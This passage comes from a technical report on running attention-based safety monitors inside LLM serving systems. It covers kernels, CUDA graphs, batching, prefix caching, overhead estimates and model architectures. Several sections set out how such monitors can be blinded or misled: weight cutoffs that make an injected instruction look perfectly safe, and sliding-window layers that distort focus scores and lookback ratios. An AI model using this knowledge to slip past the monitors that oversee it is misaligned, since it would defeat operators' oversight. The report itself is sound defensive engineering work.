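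Lookups work when the positions the monitor needs are known in advance. A separate kernel recomputes those few scores and converts them to weights with the stored log-sum-exp. It can run after any attention kernel that stores the log-sum-exp, so engineers do not have to modify the main kernel. LLM-Check, an earlier detector of unsupported answers, uses each token's attention weight on itself, and another, RAUQ, uses the weight on the previous token. The main kernel could also save these scores while it runs, so lookups form a separate tier mainly because Volodichev and colleagues wrote them as a separate kernel.

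A column sum is the total weight that one token receives from all later rows. Some detectors use column sums to find attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their content. The correction that makes row statistics easy to compute does not work for column sums, because each row has a different correction factor.

The problem appears when the next generated token is added to the example, with scores of 2 and 0 on the prompt tokens and −1 on both generated ones. After the first tile, the first prompt token has contributed an exponential of 1 in each of the two rows, so its column adds up to 2. Its final weight is 0.259 in the original row and 0.810 in the new row, where the later scores are much lower than its own. The true column sum is therefore 1.07. A kernel that had kept only the total of 2 couldn't recover this, because the two contributions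 have to be multiplied by different factors. To keep them separate, it would have to store the whole column.

The second pass avoids this by starting only after the log-sum-exp of every row is final. A separate kernel then recomputes each score, converts it to a finished weight and adds it to the sum for its column. The kernel holds one block of keys while it loops over the queries, the reverse of the order in the first pass, so that each column's sum builds up in one place. It doesn't need the values, which saves half of the matrix multiplication.

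Some row statistics also need the second pass, because the kernel cannot correct them at the end without reading the individual weights again. One example is the number of weights in a row that exceed 0.01, since a weight may be above the cutoff after the first tile and below it at the end.

Full storage is still needed for statistics that depend on the pattern of the whole matrix, such as those used by a detector that treats tokens as points in a graph and attention weights as the links between them. For the 4,000-token prompt and 500-token answer, the matrices of all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B would take up about 4.6 GiB, while the prompt masses, at four bytes each, take up about 2.2 MiB. Volodichev and colleagues warn that someone may yet find a way to compute a statistic from one of their resource-intensive tiers with fewer resources.

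Statistics computed in the pass are also more accurate than those computed from a stored matrix. The usual stored format rounds every weight to about three significant digits, whereas the kernel works with unrounded 32-bit values. The mean error in prompt mass was 0.0022 with stored weights and 0.00000013 with the kernel. The extra accuracy probably benefits a monitor only slightly, since both methods ranked the heads in almost the same order.

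The main limitation is that Volodichev and colleagues compute the statistics for a complete answer in one call, which suits a check after the model has finished writing. A monitor meant to interrupt an answer has to work during decode, where each request has only one new attention row per step. To keep the GPU busy, decode kernels divide that row's keys among several computing units and then merge the partial results.

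Such a merge would still give the correct prompt sum. If one unit handled the example's prompt tokens, it would finish with a maximum of 2, a running sum of 1.135 and a prompt sum of 1.135. A second unit, with only the generated token, would finish with a maximum of 3, a running sum of 1 and a prompt sum of 0. Rescaling the first unit's sums by 0.368 and adding the second unit's gives a prompt sum of 0.418 and a running sum of 1.418, so the prompt mass is again 0.295. Volodichev and colleagues point out that this merging is possible, but they have not written a kernel that does it. Their existing kernel also doesn't support layers with a sliding window, in which each token attends only to recent ones.

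### Keeping only the large weights

FlashInspect, the modified kernel in ORIGAMI, was designed for live serving. Blum and colleagues replace the ordinary kernel with it only when an active monitor needs attention weights. The monitor receives a list of all weights above a chosen cutoff, with the position, head and layer of each.

The method works because a token's share of the running sum can only fall as the kernel works through a row, since every further token adds to the sum. If the share is already below the cutoff when the kernel reaches the token, the final weight will be too, so the kernel can drop the token. Otherwise, it keeps the token's score as a candidate. A second, short kernel converts the candidates to final weights and removes those below the cutoff.

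With a cutoff of 0.3 in the running example, the first prompt token becomes a candidate after the first tile because its share is 0.881, while the second, at 0.119, is excluded. The generated token then becomes a candidate at 0.705. The final check removes the first prompt token because its final weight is only 0.259, leaving just the generated token on the list.

At most 100 weights in a row can reach a cutoff of 0.01, but there may be many more candidates before the row is finished, particularly if the scores keep rising. Blum and colleagues reserve space for 16 times the maximum, or 1,600 candidates per row at that cutoff. If a row needs more, the kernel marks the request's output as incomplete, which never happened in their experiments. A safety monitor would still need a rule for such requests, since an incomplete list is not evidence that a request is harmless.

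Blum and colleagues argue that applications usually need only the large weights or those at particular positions. That holds for the jailbreak detector they built on FlashInspect, which looks for prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Their survey also counts Lookback Lens among the methods that need only some of the weights, but discarding weights below a cutoff can badly distort a lookback ratio.

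Suppose that a head spreads half its attention evenly over a 5,000-token prompt. Each prompt token gets a weight of 0.0001, and together they get

5,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5

A cutoff of 0.01 removes all the prompt tokens' weights of 0.0001 from the list, so the prompt mass appears to be 0 instead of 0.5. If the other half of the attention is spread over 1,000 generated tokens at 0.0005 each, the cutoff removes those weights too. The true lookback ratio is 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.0005) = 0.17, but with an empty list the monitor would have to divide zero by zero. Lowering the cutoff to 0.0001 would keep these weights, but the list would then be as long as the row, so FlashInspect would save nothing.

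A cutoff could cause a more dangerous error in a focus score. If ten instruction tokens have a weight of 0.02 each and 2,000 data tokens have 0.0001 each, the instruction and the data each receive 0.2 in total, and the focus score is 0.5. After a cutoff of 0.01, only the instruction remains and the score rises to 1, which would make the prompt look perfectly safe. A real injected instruction may well receive weights above the cutoff, but a monitor should not depend on that. Adding a running prompt sum to FlashInspect would work better for both statistics, and nothing in its design prevents this.

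### Recomputing the weights of chosen heads

vLLM Hook leaves the attention kernel alone and works with its inputs. In the version of November 2026, Ko and colleagues divide the work between a worker inside vLLM, which copies the queries and keys, and an analyzer, which afterwards recomputes the attention weights and the monitor's score.

The recomputed weights are exact apart from rounding, so the analyzer can derive any statistic from them, including sums of small weights. The analyzer is ordinary Python code, which is much easier to write and change than a GPU kernel. Many models rotate queries and keys to encode each token's position, and copies taken before this rotation give the wrong weights. Blum and colleagues list the points before and after the rotation as separate places to attach a monitor. When several attention heads share one set of keys, as in Qwen3-8B, the analyzer has to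 match each query with the right keys.

Keys take up more space than the attention weights that the analyzer computes from them. At 8,192 tokens, one row of weights takes up 16 KiB, while the keys used to compute it, with 128 numbers per token, take up 2 MiB. That much data is acceptable once per prompt and for a few heads. But Lookback Lens needs a row from each head at every step of the answer, so the analyzer would have to repeat the query-key multiplication for the entire model at each step. Keeping a running sum over the prompt inside the kernel avoids this, because the kernel already computes the scores. vLLM Hook therefore suits a monitor for prompt injection much better than one for unsupported answers.

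### CUDA graphs

All of these methods add operations to an inference program designed to run a fixed sequence of them. The CPU normally sends kernels to the GPU one at a time. With a small model, each kernel finishes so quickly that the GPU spends much of its time waiting for the next one. Inference software avoids this delay by using Nvidia's CUDA graphs, which record the whole sequence of kernels once and then replay it without the CPU having to send each kernel.

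A replay uses the same array sizes and memory addresses as the recording and skips any Python code that ran between the kernels. Research monitors usually read a model's internals through forward hooks, which are Python functions that run whenever the model reaches a certain layer. Ko and colleagues note that such hooks run only when the software launches the operations individually. The hooks may therefore stop running when a team moves its monitor from research code to a fast server.

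vLLM Hook solves this by making the copying part of the recording. Before the recording starts, it reserves a fixed area of memory for each layer. The graph copies the queries and keys into that area at every step, and code outside the graph collects them before the next step overwrites them. ORIGAMI similarly adds the monitor's kernels to the graph, and can disable them there when an operator switches the monitor off.

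A CUDA graph covers more of the model in decode than in prefill. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, the default setting uses one full graph for batches in which every request is in decode. For batches that include any prefill, it uses graphs for everything except attention. The documentation calls this running attention "eagerly", but that refers only to how the software launches the kernel, which is still fused and does not materialise the matrix. A monitor for prompt injection, which works at the end of prefill, can therefore intercept attention fairly easily, while a monitor that follows the answer has to work inside the full graph.

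A modified attention kernel must also be marked as able to run inside a graph. vLLM treats unmarked kernels as incompatible and normally leaves attention outside the graph in decode too. When no recorded graph fits a batch, vLLM runs that step without one, so the monitor has to work both with and without a graph.

SGLang also has several paths that a monitor must cover. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) explains that prefill and decode have separate runners, which prepare and replay graphs, and that speculative decoding adds more runners. In speculative decoding, a fast draft model proposes several tokens and the target model checks them all in one step. The monitor then receives several rows per request at once and must discard the rows for rejected tokens, or it will include text that the user never sees.

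### Mixed batches and split heads

Research code often processes one text at a time, but a server batches many requests and changes the batch at every step as requests arrive and finish. It joins their tokens into one long array. In one step, that array might hold the last 300 prompt tokens of request A, followed by one newly generated token each from B and C. For A, Attention Tracker needs the attention pattern of row 300, the last prompt token, while rows 301 and 302 belong to other users. At the next step, A will also have a single row, and a new request's prompt may fill the others.

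The monitor therefore needs a record of which rows belong to which request. vLLM Hook makes this record each time vLLM prepares a step, and uses it to extract the queries and keys of requests with monitoring enabled. ORIGAMI keeps a table with one bit for each pair of request and monitor, at a fixed address so that the recorded graph can read it. Graphs also add padding rows, which the monitor must ignore. If the server has recorded graphs for four and eight requests, a batch of five will use the larger one, with three rows of padding.

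Servers often process long prompts in chunks so that other users don't have to wait. A 10,000-token prompt split into chunks of 2,048 tokens takes five steps, and only the fifth contains the last prompt token. A monitor that took the last row of every chunk would compute four of its five focus scores for arbitrary tokens in the middle of the prompt.

Large models also run on several GPUs at once, usually with tensor parallelism, in which each GPU computes a share of the heads in every layer. If two GPUs divide Qwen3-8B's 32 heads equally, the second one holds heads 16 to 31 but numbers them from 0. Head 20 in a configuration file is then head 4 on the second GPU, and a monitor that ignored the split could read the wrong head without producing an error. vLLM Hook works out which heads each GPU holds before it copies anything. Collecting the results is easy because each head contributes only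 a few numbers.

Some kernels in vLLM also support decode context parallelism, which divides the tokens in the key-value cache among GPUs, so each GPU computes only part of a row. In the running example, a GPU with the prompt tokens would compute a prompt mass of 1 and a GPU with the generated token would compute 0. Averaging them would give 0.5, which is wrong. The GPUs must exchange their running maximums and sums. The merging method for decode kernels then gives the correct value of 0.295.

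### Cached prompt prefixes

Many requests to the same service begin with identical text, such as a long system prompt with the operator's instructions. Servers keep the keys and values of this text and reuse them for the next request that starts the same way. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes the practice as having almost no downside, since it does not change the model's output, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic use it.

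vLLM stores keys and values in blocks and reuses only full blocks with an identical beginning. In the documentation's example, with four tokens per block, a new request has 14 prompt tokens, and the first ten match an earlier request. The two full blocks cover eight of them, so vLLM computes only the remaining six tokens. The other eight attention rows never exist for this request. Nor can a monitor recompute them from the cache, which contains keys and values but no queries.

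New tokens still attend to the cached ones, as AWS Neuron's *Prefill Processing* explains for Amazon's AI chips, so the six new rows are complete. The model must always process the last prompt token, because it uses that token's output to choose the first word of the answer. Attention Tracker and Lookback Lens use only that token's row and the rows of the answer, so both can work with a cached prefix. But vLLM Hook's approach requires the keys of the whole prompt. Code that copies keys only as the model computes them would miss those of the first eight tokens and would have to fetch them from the cache.

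Caching the system prompt is a more serious problem for detectors that average over every row of the prompt, such as SinkProbe, which uses column sums, and the original version of LLM-Check. They would average over different rows depending on what the server had in memory, so the same request could get two different scores. Volodichev and colleagues avoid this by using only the rows of the answer, but they acknowledge that this makes the statistic a different feature, and they have not compared how well the two versions detect unsupported answers.

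Because a token never attends to later ones, the attention rows of a shared prefix are the same for every request that uses it. A server could therefore store row statistics alongside the cached keys and values, if the monitor was running when the server first processed the prefix. Alternatively, vLLM lets each request include a `cache_salt`, a string that limits cache reuse to requests with the same string, mainly to protect privacy between customers. A self-hoster can give each monitored request a unique string, which forces vLLM to compute the whole prompt again and makes every row available, but those requests lose the savings from caching.

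## What attention monitoring costs in time, throughput and memory

Published slowdowns from reading or changing a model's internals range from under 1% to more than 500%. The range is this wide mostly because researchers have measured different things against different baselines.

### Four costs and a baseline

Added latency is the extra time a user waits for the first token or between later ones. Lost throughput is the drop in tokens a server processes per second across all its users. The two percentages differ even when they have the same cause. If every decode step takes 35% longer, throughput falls by 26%, because 1/1.35 = 0.74.

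Added memory use matters even if nothing slows down at first, because the GPU's main memory also holds the key-value cache. The more memory a monitor takes up, the fewer requests the server can handle at once. The last of the four overheads is the monitor's own computation, such as the logistic regression in Lookback Lens, and it is usually the smallest.

These percentages mean little without a baseline. Volodichev and colleagues timed a single attention layer on an H100 with a text of 100,000 tokens, 30% of which were the answer. The layer took 387 ms with all their row statistics switched on. Without any statistics, it took 351 ms with Nvidia's cuDNN library and 523 ms with FlashAttention-2. Monitoring therefore made attention 10% slower or 26% faster, depending on which of these standard kernels the server would otherwise have used.

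The choice of baseline matters just as much. On texts of at most about 1,000 tokens, Volodichev and colleagues' kernels took 1.26 ms per layer, while plain code that stored the attention matrix for all heads at once took 1.19 ms. Plain code that looped over the heads one at a time took 35.9 ms, which would have made the kernels look 28 times faster. Their main results use the faster plain code as the baseline.

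### An estimate for Qwen3-8B

A monitor could compute lookback ratios by recomputing every head's attention weights at every decode step. The GPU spends most of decode moving data rather than calculating, so the extra memory traffic gives a rough estimate of the extra time.

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every key has 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the keys for one token take up

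36 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 73,728 bytes

so the keys for 8,192 tokens take up 0.604 GB. The values take up the same amount, which means that ordinary attention already reads 1.208 GB to generate one token. The GPU also has to read the model's 8.2 billion parameters, another 16.4 GB. For a single request that makes 17.6 GB per step, and reading the keys a second time adds 0.604/17.6, or about 3%.

A larger batch changes this figure greatly because the GPU reads the parameters once per step for the whole batch, but each request has its own keys and values.

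| Requests in the batch | Parameters | Keys and values | Total per step | Keys read again | Added traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 GB | 1.2 GB | 17.6 GB | 0.6 GB | 3% |
| 8 | 16.4 GB | 9.7 GB | 26.1 GB | 4.8 GB | 19% |
| 32 | 16.4 GB | 38.7 GB | 55.1 GB | 19.3 GB | 35% |

On an A100, which reads memory at about 2 TB per second, a step for 32 requests would take at least 27.5 ms without the monitor and 37.2 ms with it. With larger batches or longer contexts, the added memory traffic approaches 50%, because keys make up half of the cache. A test with a single request can therefore make the overhead of recomputation look ten times smaller than it would be on a busy server.

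The estimate assumes that all requests are in decode, that they share no cached prefix, and that every layer attends to the full context. It ignores the recomputed attention weights, which take up only 19 MB per request per step. It also assumes that the code reads each set of keys once for the four attention heads that share it in Qwen3-8B. Code that read the keys separately for each head would move four times as much data, which would add 140% for the batch of 32.

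A running sum inside the attention kernel would add only arithmetic and none of this traffic.

Batch size hardly matters for a prompt-injection monitor. Even if Attention Tracker recomputed its one row per prompt for every head, it would read 0.604 GB once, which takes an A100 about 0.3 ms. Processing an 8,192-token prompt takes about 134 trillion operations, at roughly two per parameter per token. That takes 0.43 seconds at the A100's peak rate of 312 trillion operations per second, so the monitor would add less than 0.1% to the processing time.

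### Checking a finished answer

Volodichev and colleagues measured the time needed to check an answer after the model has generated it. They ran Qwen3-8B on one H100 with a batch size of one, and processed a prompt and a complete answer in a single pass. During the pass, their kernels computed the statistics used by five published detectors, for every head in every layer. Computing these statistics made the pass take 16% longer at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer at 35,000.

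These percentages exclude the pass itself. A live service has already generated the answer, so rereading the whole text to check it is extra work, and computing the statistics adds 16% or 1.4% to that. The service could avoid most of the rereading by keeping the keys and values from generation and reprocessing only the answer. Volodichev and colleagues suggest this but have not built it.

The overhead shrinks with length partly because much of it is a fixed delay on the CPU. On five very short texts of 90 to 253 tokens, the pass took 108 ms with statistics and 33 ms without, but the GPU was busy for only 18 ms and 13 ms of that, and the rest was mostly waiting. In each layer, the research code launched 88 extra kernels and stopped ten times to read a value back from the GPU. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B finishes its own work so quickly that the same kind of delay added about 170% to the running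 time at 2,000 tokens and 6% at 35,000. Volodichev and colleagues expect that compiled code with CUDA graphs could remove most of this delay.

The other reason is that the kernels compute statistics only for the rows of the answer. Very long test inputs tend to be nearly all prompt, and in one reported example the answer had at most 156 tokens. Models that write long chains of reasoning would not benefit as much. When the answer made up 30% of the text, a single attention layer took 3–14% longer with row statistics than the same kernel took with its statistics switched off, and this increase showed no sign of declining between 15,000 and 100,000 tokens. Adding column sums, which require a second pass over the scores, raised the increase to 32–47%. Attention is only part of a model's work, so the whole model would slow down by less than this, but probably by more than 1.4%.

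Storing the attention matrix was no slower than using the kernels for short answers, but it became slower once answers exceeded about 100 tokens. On the heaviest sample, a 7,200-token text with 785 answer tokens, storing the matrix added 501 ms to the pass, while the kernels added 53 ms. The kernels were also faster on larger batches. With eight short texts at a time, a layer took 4.71 ms with the kernels and 7.60 ms with stored matrices.

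### Monitoring on a busy server

Blum and colleagues tested FlashInspect, their kernel that exports only the large weights, under conditions much closer to those of a commercial service. They ran Llama-3.1-8B in vLLM on two A100s, with 16,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers. They sent 250 requests without limiting the arrival rate, so the server's batch was always full. The baseline was unmodified vLLM with CUDA graphs.

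| Method | Time between tokens | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|
| FlashInspect | +4.9% | −5.2% |
| Recomputing the weights | +22.7% | −19.9% |

The figures for recomputation fall within the range estimated for Qwen3-8B, but they are only a rough check on the estimate. The model and the context length differ, the server was processing some prompts while generating answers to others, and Blum and colleagues do not give the batch size.

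They also do not specify how many layers the test covered. In their diagram of the system, the jailbreak detector uses FlashInspect in layers 24 to 31, eight of the model's 32. If the timing test used the same eight, a monitor that reads every layer, as Lookback Lens does, could add up to four times the overhead. The 5% slowdown is therefore good evidence of the overhead when a monitor reads only some layers, but weaker evidence when it reads all of them.

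Running several monitors together reduces throughput more. In another test on Llama-3.1-8B, six programs ran at once, some monitoring the model and others changing its behaviour, and throughput was 9.7% below that of plain vLLM. Throughput recovered as the researchers switched the programs off one by one, and it matched plain vLLM once all six were off. Disabling a program this way takes microseconds, whereas restarting the server without it takes 28 seconds. An operator could therefore leave a slow monitor installed and turn it on only during a suspected attack.

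Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some of these programs than without them, and Blum and colleagues traced the speedup to a change in how data were aligned in memory. A difference of around 1% may therefore come more from such incidental effects than from the monitoring itself.

### Two meanings of "eager"

Two other results seem to contradict each other. Bar-Shalom and colleagues use eager attention in LEMON, a monitor that scores an answer while the model is still writing it, and report that it adds only 6–8% to the time of each decode step. Blum and colleagues report that two research tools slowed generation by 154% and 443%, which they attribute to eager execution.

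"Eager" refers to two different things. Eager attention writes the attention matrix to memory, whereas eager execution means running without CUDA graphs, which any attention kernel allows. The 154% and 443% figures are increases in the time between tokens when the tools NNsight and TransformerLens steered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering adds a vector to the hidden states to change the model's behaviour and doesn't require attention weights, so these figures don't measure the overhead of storing them.

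A third tool, EasySteer, supports this explanation. It runs inside vLLM, whose attention kernels stay fused even when CUDA graphs are off. With simple steering inside the full graph, EasySteer was about as fast as ORIGAMI. When it had to split the graph and run part of the work from Python, the time between tokens rose by up to 68%. In eager mode, four more varied programs raised it by 148–510%. The three cases differed mainly in how much of the work ran outside the graph, although the programs were not identical either.

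The baselines differ as well. Blum and colleagues compared each tool with an optimised server under full load. Bar-Shalom and colleagues timed Llama-2-13B on one text, the first question in a test set, and compared it with an unmonitored decode step that used PyTorch's standard fused attention. Writing one step's weights to memory costs little in that situation. Llama-2-13B has 40 layers of 40 heads, so at its maximum context of 4,096 tokens they take up

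40 × 40 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 13 MB

compared with 26 GB of parameters that the GPU has to read anyway.

The unmonitored step was also rather slow. The faster version of LEMON added 2.6 ms, or 6%, so the step without it must have taken about 43 ms. An A100 can read 26 GB of parameters in 13 ms. Bar-Shalom and colleagues do not name the GPU in their account of the timing, and it may have been slower than an A100. If not, it probably spent much of the 43 ms waiting for the CPU, as often happens in research code. If LEMON added the same 2.6 ms to a 13 ms step on a fast server, the overhead would be 20%.

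These results don't really conflict, because eager attention adds little time when decoding a single request, whereas running a server without CUDA graphs slows it down a lot, whatever the monitor reads. A team that had to give up CUDA graphs to run LEMON on vLLM could face a slowdown far above 8%.

In LEMON's timing, the neural network that produces the score took only 0.3 of the 2.6 ms. The rest went into extracting the attention weights and updating the graph of tokens that the network takes as input, so making the network faster would hardly help.

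### Memory

Kawasaki and Lee found that Attention Tracker added only a few milliseconds to prompt processing but raised peak memory at 2,048 tokens from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB. A classifier that reads hidden states needed 2.2 GB. Attention Tracker's increase came from eager attention, which stored a full matrix for every head even though the monitor uses only the last row of each.

They do not name the model used for this comparison, but the numbers point to one with 1,024 heads, such as Llama-3-8B, which they tested elsewhere in the study. Its matrices would take up

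1,024 × 2,048 × 2,048 × 2 bytes = 8 GiB

which is close to the increase they measured. (The 1.7 GB is too small to include the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, so it probably counts only the memory that the pass itself needed.) The last rows of all 1,024 heads would take up just 4 MiB. Kawasaki and Lee point out that code which kept only the last row could reduce the cost, but they did not write it.

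Even if a monitor needs 8 GiB of server memory only briefly, the operator has to keep that space free. It could otherwise hold the key-value caches of seven requests to Qwen3-8B with 8,192 tokens each.

The kernels of Volodichev and colleagues need far less memory. They store five four-byte numbers for each of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads, which is 22.5 KiB per answer token, or about 11 MiB for a 500-token answer. The key-value cache takes 144 KiB per token, so these numbers add about 16% to the memory for the answer and nothing to the memory for the prompt. Averaging the statistics within each layer, as they suggest, would make the memory needed independent of the answer's length.

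Their heaviest sample also shows that computing a matrix can take much more memory than storing it. For one layer, the stored weights for 785 answer tokens in a 7,200-token text take up about 345 MiB. But peak memory rose by 2.1 GiB, probably because the plain code computes softmax with 32-bit numbers and holds several temporary copies. With the kernels, peak memory rose by 23 MiB.

In a test by Blum and colleagues, sparse autoencoders reduced throughput more through the memory they occupied than through their computation. These are large additional networks that translate a hidden state into a long list of features, most of them zero. The test used Llama-3.1-70B on four A100s, and the autoencoders occupied 11.5 GB on each. Switching off their computation raised the rate of completed requests by 12%. Returning their memory to the key-value cache raised it by another 20%, because the server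 could then handle about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

### Activation probes, LLM judges and repeated runs

The estimate for Qwen3-8B can be extended to other kinds of monitor. Suppose a request has a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 500, and an A100 generates answers in batches of 32. Processing the prompt takes at least 0.43 seconds of GPU time, and the request's share of 500 decode steps takes at least another 0.43, for a total of 0.86 seconds. Real software is slower than these theoretical limits, but the proportions are still useful.

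| Monitor | Extra work per request | Extra GPU time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe on one layer | A weighted sum of 4,096 numbers per token | Under 1 ms | Under 0.1% |
| Focus score from recomputed weights | Reading the keys again once | 0.3 ms | Under 0.1% |
| Lookback ratios from recomputed weights | Reading the keys again at each of 500 steps | 151 ms | 18% |
| Judge model of the same size | Reading the prompt and the answer once | 457 ms | 53% |
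| Second run of the target model | Processing the whole request again | 861 ms | 100% |

Measurements support the low figure for activation probes, though launching even a tiny program takes some time. When Blum and colleagues probed or steered one layer or all layers of Llama-3.1-8B, latency and throughput worsened by 0.5–5.6%. In a wider test of nine programs on four models, with 512-token prompts and 128-token answers, throughput fell by an average of 1.84%, and a single-layer probe had one of the smallest losses. The 5.2% loss with FlashInspect came from much longer texts, so comparing it with these results does not reveal how much more overhead comes from monitoring attention than from monitoring hidden states.

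Reading hidden states can also slow generation. A sparse autoencoder on one layer increased the time between tokens by 2.6–9.1%, and autoencoders on five layers increased it by 13.5–42.8%. A small classifier on attention statistics can add less overhead.

A judge model needs more computation than an attention-based monitor, and how much more depends on its size relative to the target model. An 8-billion-parameter judge would need about 12% as much computation as a 70-billion-parameter target to read the same text. The nine judges that Volodichev and colleagues tested wrote only one word, true or false, so nearly all of their computation went to reading the text. A judge can also run on a separate machine and needs no changes to the attention kernel.

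Bar-Shalom and colleagues think judges need too much compute to monitor an answer as it appears. This is true if the judge rereads everything at each check. Checking a 500-token answer after every eight tokens would mean 63 readings of more than 8,000 tokens each, or about 28 seconds of GPU time. But if the judge keeps its key-value cache, it reads each token only once, plus a short question at every check. With a 50-token question, the total reading time would be a little over 0.6 seconds. That is still much more than LEMON needs, but it might be acceptable for a high-risk service.

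Methods that run the target model again add the most computation. Kawasaki and Lee cite two examples, MELON and SmoothLLM. MELON doubles the computation for each step of an agent by repeating the step with the user's request hidden. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injected instruction. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, runs the model on 10 to 50 slightly altered copies of the prompt. The advantage of both methods is that they don't need access to the model's internals.

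### Larger models and longer sessions

All the detailed measurements of attention extraction come from models with at most 13 billion parameters. Blum and colleagues ran their jailbreak detector on Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion parameters, but only with 512-token prompts and 128-token answers. Attention makes up a small part of the computation at these lengths. None of the four studies measured a model of the size and context length that the leading providers offer.

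A rough calculation suggests that recomputing the attention weights of all heads would add proportionally less memory traffic in a larger model at the same batch size. A typical 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads has about 140 GB of parameters, and its keys for 8,192 tokens take up 1.34 GB. That is more than eight times the parameters of Qwen3-8B but only about twice the keys. In a batch of 32, recomputation would therefore add 19% to memory traffic, compared with 35% for Qwen3-8B. However, large models run on many GPUs, and providers can fill them with larger batches; at 128 requests, the increase would again be about 35%.

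Long agent sessions are harder for monitors that follow the answer. An agent that reads files and web pages for an hour may build up a context of 100,000 tokens. In a model laid out like Qwen3-8B, the keys for that context would take up 7.4 GB, and rereading them at each step would add 24% to memory traffic even for a single request.

A prompt-injection monitor should slow the agent down less, although it has to run every time a tool returns new text. Suppose the agent has 100,000 tokens of context and reads 1,000 new ones, with everything earlier in the cache. Processing the new tokens would take an A100 at least 240 ms, and recomputing the last row of attention weights for every head would add about 4 ms, or 1.5%. Recomputing it for only the few heads that Attention Tracker selects would take negligible time.

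The same monitor could not run with eager attention, because the full attention matrices of Qwen3-8B would take up 23 TB at 100,000 tokens. Memory has already limited research on agents. Kawasaki and Lee used only two of the task collections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, because their GPU lacked the memory for the others. That left them with only 51 samples of agent tasks, where prompt injection does the most damage.

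## How attention differs between model architectures, and which statistics survive

The examples so far assume that every head gives a weight to every token the model has read, and that these weights add up to 1. This is true of Qwen3-8B and most other models in the experiments, but developers have since changed attention so that models need fewer computing resources to process long texts. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classified 58 publicly documented model releases. Models that mix different kinds of attention made up none of the six releases from 2022 and 2023, nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of the 27 from 2026. Of the eleven leading open models they examined as of 22 September 2026, only K2-Horizon used ordinary attention over all tokens in every layer.

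| Design | What the attention weights range over | Do they add up to 1? | Open models that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | Every token so far | Yes | Qwen3-8B, K2-Horizon |
| Multi-head latent attention | Every token so far | Yes | Kimi K3, in 24 of 93 layers |
| Sliding window | The most recent tokens | Yes, unless the model has a learned sink | Gemma 3, gpt-oss |
| Learned sparse selection | The tokens or blocks that the layer selects | Yes | DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5.3, MiniMax-M3 |
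| Compressed attention | Groups of 4 or 128 tokens, plus recent single tokens | No, because of a learned sink | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Learned sink, added to another design | The same as in that design | No | gpt-oss, MiMo-V2-Flash |
| Linear attention and state-space layers | There are no attention weights | – | Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi K3 |

### Grouped-query and latent attention

Qwen3-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Each head still has its own query and therefore its own attention weights, so the lookback ratio and the focus score work as usual.

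Multi-head latent attention saves more memory by storing one compressed vector per token in each layer. Every head multiplies this vector by its own learned matrices to get a key and a value. The vector has 576 numbers in Kimi-Linear, a small open model (*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, 2026), whereas a layer of Qwen3-8B stores 2,048 numbers per token. The heads still apply softmax over all tokens, so the statistics keep their meaning.

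Extracting the attention weights takes more work, however, because the cache holds compressed vectors instead of keys. A monitor that recomputes the weights from the cache has to apply each head's matrix itself. Rereading the cache can also add up to 100% to its memory traffic, because each compressed vector supplies both the key and the value. With a cache that stores keys and values separately, rereading adds at most 50%, but the total traffic is much larger.

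The serving software also runs different code for each design. vLLM has separate prefill and decode kernels for latent attention, and further kernels for MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4. A team that added a running sum of attention to the prompt to one kernel would have to write it again for each of the others.

### Sliding windows

In a sliding-window layer, a token attends only to the tokens just before it. Developers usually mix these layers with full-attention layers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models in which layers with a 128-token window alternate with full-attention layers. Gemma 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash also combine local and global attention, according to the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026). The newer MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 60 sliding-window layers and ten full-attention layers.

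Suppose that a prompt takes up positions 0 to 3,999 and the model is processing the token at position 6,000, in a layer with a window of 1,024. If the window includes the current token, it covers positions 4,977 to 6,000, which all belong to the answer. The mean weight on the prompt is 0, and the lookback ratio is

0 / (0 + mean weight on generated tokens) = 0

whatever the answer contains. A fully supported answer gets the same zero as an invented one. The token may still depend on the prompt, because full layers can reach it directly and because earlier answer tokens may have picked up information from it and passed it on.

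The ratio is distorted even before it reaches zero. At position 4,500, the window contains 523 prompt tokens and 501 generated ones. If a head spreads its attention evenly over them, each token gets a weight of 1/1,024, and the lookback ratio should be 0.5. But a monitor that divides the prompt's total weight by all 4,000 prompt tokens gets 0.12. The ratio in this layer falls as the answer gets longer and is zero from the 1,024th answer token onwards, or from the 128th with the 128-token window of gpt-oss. A classifier trained on short answers could wrongly flag this decline as a sign that the model is inventing things.

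Dividing by the number of prompt tokens the layer can attend to corrects the ratio at position 4,500. When the layer can't attend to any prompt tokens, the monitor should treat the ratio as missing, not zero. The monitor could also ignore windowed layers, which would leave half the layers in gpt-oss but only a seventh in MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

A focus score can fail in the same way and raise a false alarm. Suppose the user's instruction comes first and a harmless 5,000-token email follows. At the last prompt token, a head with a 1,024-token window can attend to only the end of the email, so its focus score is 0, as if an attacker had diverted all its attention. Attention Tracker's selection procedure might not exclude this head, because it uses prompts with a single sentence of data, which fit in the window. If the monitor averages three heads and the other two score 0.75, the windowed head lowers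 the average to 0.50.

### Learned sparse selection

Some newer layers choose which tokens to attend to by content instead of position. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component, called the lightning indexer, that first scores every earlier token. The heads then compute softmax over only the 2,048 tokens (*IndexCache*, 2026) with the highest scores. In a context of 100,000 tokens, about 98% of tokens therefore get no attention weight, and the weights on the remaining 2% add up to 1.

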